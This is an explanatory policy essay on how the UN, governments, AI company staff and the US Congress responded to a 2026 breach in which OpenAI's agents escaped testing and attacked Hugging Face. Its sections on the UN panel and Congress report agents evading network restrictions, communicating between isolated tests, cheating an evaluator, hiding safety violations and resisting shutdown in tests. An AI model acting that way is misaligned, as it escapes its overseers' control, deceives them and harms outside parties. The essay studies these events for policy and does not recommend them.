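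Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, had used nearly the same three conditions in February. By the report's stricter definition, the July breach was not a loss of control, because people stopped it.

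The panel gave two explanations for the breach. The obvious one was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, but made no recommendations to governments.

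Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They feared that officials would wait for researchers to fix the models even though existing principles of corporate liability would already apply. They also questioned why the panel had chosen this incident for its first brief, and called the panel's workings opaque.

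The critics are partly unfair, since the panel did put the neglected security first, but they have a point about emphasis. The breach required both the model's goal and the company's weak precautions, so a better-secured test would have prevented it even with the same model. A government can require better security now, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's goals. The panel would answer that precautions designed for today's agents may fail against agents that understand and plan around them. A minister has reason to want both liability and research, and the brief is more useful for research.

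### Company heads at the Security Council

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, so the Council heard from both the company whose models had escaped and the company those models had attacked.

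Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that people could "lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei called the technology a possible risk to humanity. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, replied that governments could not ignore them "because they are right", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. Rishi Sunak had made almost the same argument in 2023, citing the people who had signed the statement on extinction risk. Miliband promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when Britain chairs the group in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards.

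Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports overlapping requests from the speakers. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to check one another's models.

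*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines and nuclear energy, and to require developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. Bengio told the Council he understood why many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. But the breach had given outsiders something to check, and he said independent experts had now confirmed the behavior.

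Bengio's speech, given two days after the panel's brief came out, went well beyond the panel's mandate, which forbids recommendations. A listener could easily have mistaken his proposals for the findings of the panel's 40 scientists. That is a risk for the panel because its value depends on being trusted by governments that disagree with one another.

### The United States, China and a channel for incidents

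The United States rejected new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance". The day before, Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while racing China to develop it. Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same a year earlier, before Mythos and the breach, so neither event had changed the American position on this point.

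China took the opposite position and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as open to international oversight within the UN. A country in second place gives up less than the leader by accepting limits on AI, so China's position is weak evidence that scientific warnings had persuaded Beijing.

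Yet during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. At earlier meetings in New York, officials had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's account of its results gave few details.

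The channel does not restrict what developers in either country may do. It still matters, because an attack by an escaped AI could look like an attack by the country it came from. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it, and a government in that position might retaliate against the wrong party. The July breach showed that danger more clearly than any assessment had. But neither government publicly cited the breach as the reason for the channel, and the leaders would have met in September anyway, with trade and military communications also on the agenda.

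### What had changed since the panel's July report

In July the panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions. Rudaw's report that day led with this finding and with systems that resisted being shut down. The evidence came largely from laboratory tests, which a skeptic could dismiss as contrived. By September the panel could describe an actual failure at a company, drawing on disclosures from both companies and an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

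The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that since May, OpenAI's agents had been getting around network restrictions, communicating between tests that were meant to be separate, and cheating an evaluator. Some of this happened before the panel published its report on July 1. The panel's 40 scientists were warning governments about agents that break instructions, but had no means of knowing that a leading developer's agents were already doing so.

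Governments were also paying more attention to AI than they had four years earlier, though not necessarily out of alarm. The July report went to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where governments' first priority was building their own AI capacity. In September, 128 of the 194 national statements to the General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. ChatGPT and later developments probably account for most of that increase, and many speakers were concerned with fair access to the technology.

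António Guterres's requests became more specific. At the July launch, his message to governments was simply "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On November 24, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods for verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Almost five months after the July report, the UN had described the danger better and listed more exactly what was missing, but it had no new rule that bound any developer.

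### Had experts taught officials how to read the breach?

Many of the officials who responded to the July breach described it in terms of AI risk, though someone with no background in the subject could have treated it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Kill Switch Act lists loss of control among its emergencies. The House caucus named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security as its concerns, and the first two are categories that the International AI Safety Report had used. The state sponsors wrote of a warning shot and of unsolved problems of "alignment". Scientists and campaigners had been supplying these terms for years, but hardly anyone in a legislature used them before 2023.

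Experts' influence on legal texts is easier to trace. Provisions that California adopted on expert advice went into the June draft and then into the FRONTIER Act. The Morris worm of 1988 also came after years of expert warnings, but no structural reform followed. One difference in 2026 was that legislators already had drafts. Without them, a bill with definitions, deadlines and an audit system could not have appeared two days after OpenAI's admission.

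Expert work seems to have prepared willing policymakers to act quickly, but there is little sign that it persuaded anyone else. Several of those who interpreted the breach as experts would have wished already agreed with them. Bores and Wiener had written frontier AI laws before it happened, and Obernolte and Trahan already had their bill. Others relied on older ideas. Josh Hawley thought the company should pay for the damage it caused, a view that doesn't depend on any theory of misaligned goals. Kratsios listened to the scientists but still opposed new global rules.

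Officials also adopted the experts' description of the problem more readily than their remedies. Bengio wanted developers to prove a system safe before training it, but the strongest powers in the two July bills would let the government stop a model once an emergency had begun or was imminent.

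## Warnings from inside the companies after the breach

The UN's scientists could not describe how OpenAI's agents had misbehaved until the companies involved disclosed it. People who work at AI companies may find out sooner. Two insider warnings reached Congress in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In July more than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow AI development, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone.

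### The option to slow down

The employees' petition, Pacing the Frontier, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the breach. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They named no particular tools. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of designing their successors, because progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as neutral, government-backed rules, with a way to verify that every company is slowing down at the same time.

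A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Two days later there were 1,273 "verified" signatories, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (Le360, 2026). Anyone can look up where the named signatories work, but for the anonymous ones readers have to trust the petition's organizers. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped the organizers, according to *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder).

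Many of the signatories were senior. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Meta's chief AI scientist also signed, although no Meta leader had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The AI commentator Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing, even though its founder, Elon Musk, had signed the 2023 pause letter.

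Zvi also quotes a first-day estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff counts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are weak evidence of what the other employees thought, since many of them do not work on research and some had probably not yet seen the petition.

The 2023 pause letter demanded an immediate six-month halt, and few of its signatories worked at the leading companies. The 2026 petition came from inside those companies and asked only for the means to arrange a slowdown later. It asked the US government to do this work, so company leaders had again signed a text that required nothing of them. The pause letter had told companies to stop on their own and called on governments to step in if they did not.

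Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and OpenAI said that AI development might become so fast that the world would need to pace it. The companies had not conceded as much in 2023.

The petition's modest request attracted people who disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares, who had argued in 2022 that warning shots would change little, thought the wording was too soft. The petition began with the statement that a good outcome was "not guaranteed", but Soares wrote that experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilization was 2–20% or above 90%. He added that officials would immediately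 close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it like that.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

The petition depends on the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down by itself. If one company slows and its rivals do not, it loses customers and influence while the danger remains. If its rivals do slow, it can gain by continuing. Each company therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI signatories, raised the further problem that a private agreement among the companies might break antitrust law.

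Competition does not rule out every pause. Altman says OpenAI paused its model training after the breach. The claim that competition prevents a pause is also convenient for the people who make it, because it lets them continue work they call dangerous without accepting much of the blame.

The petition drew little official support. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, but in September the administration rejected a pause. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the petition on August 4 in his office's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He mentioned the models that had escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic before he mentioned the petition, and he asked for mandatory rules, a demand the petition did not include.

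In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of the three state frontier laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they looked to the companies rather than the federal government to arrange it.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8 Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry altogether. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he also gave up his Anthropic shares.

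Some colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Rozen found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff and included legislators who rarely say much about AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of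 the Kill Switch Act, asked for prudence because "we need AI to flourish".

Not every Democrat was impressed. The top Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the legislator supported a select committee on AI, partly so that their staff would not have to spend time learning the subject. A warning can therefore help start a new institution even when it fails to persuade an official.

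House leaders did very little. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers. He said Congress should not "smother American innovation". On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

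### Did the resignation produce a Senate bill?

Two days after Coxon's post, news broke that three senators were preparing a bipartisan AI safety bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. People familiar with the talks said the resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

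The dates contradict this, at least as an account of the bill's origin. In late July Thune told Reuters that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". On July 30 Klobuchar promised to advance it with him immediately after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing Punchbowl News, reported that the three senators had already come close to an agreement that summer, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against developers. The resignation may have revived the talks or given the senators a reason to speak about them.

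OpenAI added to the pressure that week. On September 9 it announced that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and it emailed a number of congressional offices urging them to act.

By mid-September the senators were discussing a "duty of care". Under this proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a model's release. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

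The revival was brief. On September 11, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators differed over how far to go. Five days later, the window for passing anything before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. By September 29, three weeks after the resignation, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said his committee could take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Trump had suggested he would not sign new AI rules, since he thought existing powers were adequate. The senators' bill had not become law by early December.

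Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced an even older bill in September 2025, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). That was before the Mythos announcement, the breach and both insider warnings. The bill would set up a Department of Energy program to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers would have to submit information to the program before deploying them. A week after Coxon resigned, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. This bill had not become law by early December either.

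### What insiders add, and what outsiders can check

Employees can see their company's unreleased models, failed tests and internal arguments about safety. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have no right to see any of this. Employees can also testify to what developers believe. Coxon's most quoted claim was about those beliefs, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it, so officials now have little reason to doubt that some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone.

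Forfeiting his shares made Coxon's warning more credible, because someone who did not mean it would be less likely to give them up. Technology companies usually release shares to staff over several years, so he had probably earned few or none after four months. But the shares he could have earned by staying were presumably worth a great deal, given Anthropic's valuation.

A costly warning is evidence that the person is sincere, which is different from being right. Suppose that 40% of researchers at such a company would come to fear extinction if the danger were real, and 30% would if it were not, because worried people tend to seek out these jobs. An official who starts at 50% and learns that one randomly chosen researcher is sincerely afraid should move only to about 57%:

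0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.57

Coxon was not randomly chosen either. Among more than 5,000 employees, a few may be frightened enough to leave whether the danger is large or small. He had also been there only four months, which gave him less time than most of his colleagues to learn how the company works.

Hubinger's reply may therefore be more useful to an official than the resignation. He made no comparable sacrifice, but he runs the relevant research, and his admission that Anthropic had no plan reflects badly on his own employer. An auditor with the right to enter the company could also check his claim now by asking to see the plan, which is not possible with a prediction about the end of the decade.

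Staff usually owe their employer confidentiality, so those who speak in public tend to give opinions without the test results behind them. Nearly a quarter of the petition's first-day signatories withheld their names, which protected them from retaliation but made their signatures less informative, because they risked less by signing. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, which might let evidence reach officials without becoming public.

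Most insiders also have money at stake. Employees who stay typically own shares, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might preserve the leading companies' advantage over smaller rivals. Anthropic supported slowing down in general when it endorsed the petition. That same summer, according to Newsquawk, it resisted one means of making it slow down, a continuing government power over developers. The company may have had good reasons, such as fear of arbitrary orders after its experience with export controls in June.

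Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and took the AI companies' call for it as a sign that the danger was invented. Others see the same behavior as evidence of sincerity. Neither side can show that it is right without access to the models.

Outside experts can help by checking what insiders say. Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of Congress in the week after the resignation. The expected speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. All three could speak without a current employer's permission. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in a letter asking the Senate for a more lasting check through mandatory, independent audits of advanced models, because neither the public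 nor legislators had any meaningful insight into what unreleased systems could do.

### Would Congress have listened without the breach?

The warnings may have received attention only because a real incident came first. Several official texts support this explanation. Gottheimer began with the escaped models, and Hawley and Blumenthal based their argument on hacking by AI agents. On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, Hawley wrote to OpenAI to ask about the breach, not about extinction. The letter from ARI and its allies cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. Insiders had also warned before the breach, but Congress did not react in a comparable way. In 2024, for example, employees of AI companies backed California's SB 1047.

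The breach explains only part of the response. The petition's main idea was older, since Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. Without the breach, staff at rival companies might never have signed a common text, but the argument available to them would have been much the same. In Congress, the timing suggests that Coxon prompted the wider group of legislators to speak up. OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the breach seven weeks before he resigned, and some legislators had responded with bills and letters, but the wider group spoke up within days of his post.

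Even that week does not isolate the effect of the insiders' warnings, because new reports about OpenAI's agents were circulating at the same time. Blumenthal asked Altman about claims that the agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate with one another. The breach probably made the insiders' warnings easier to believe, while the resignation largely determined when legislators spoke. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 shows that an insider can attract political attention without any incident, but ChatGPT had already made AI vivid to politicians.

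### Congress in early December 2026

The breach and the warnings together have changed which bills legislators are willing to propose. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, had three Republicans and three Democrats among its initial sponsors, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the think tank FAI. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

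Two other proposals have joined it: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compared the three on December 4 and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows how they differ.

| Proposal | Distinctive powers or duties | Main limitation |
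|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Fewer new duties than the other two | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Covers release, though the July breach happened during internal testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Only one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |

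The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees asked for in July, since it would give the government a legal way to slow the growth of AI capabilities. But it would apply only to the United States, and the signatories wanted an international effort because they feared that one country would not slow down alone.

States have continued to legislate. According to LaCasse, by mid-September Gavin Newsom had signed two more California laws, one on independent organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models and one on a public registry of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so neither the breach nor the resignation can have inspired them.

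Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Any bill not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats, who will then hold the majority, said in September that they would take up AI in 2027.

None of the three proposals is law, so neither the breach nor the insiders' warnings has yet produced a binding federal statute. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028.
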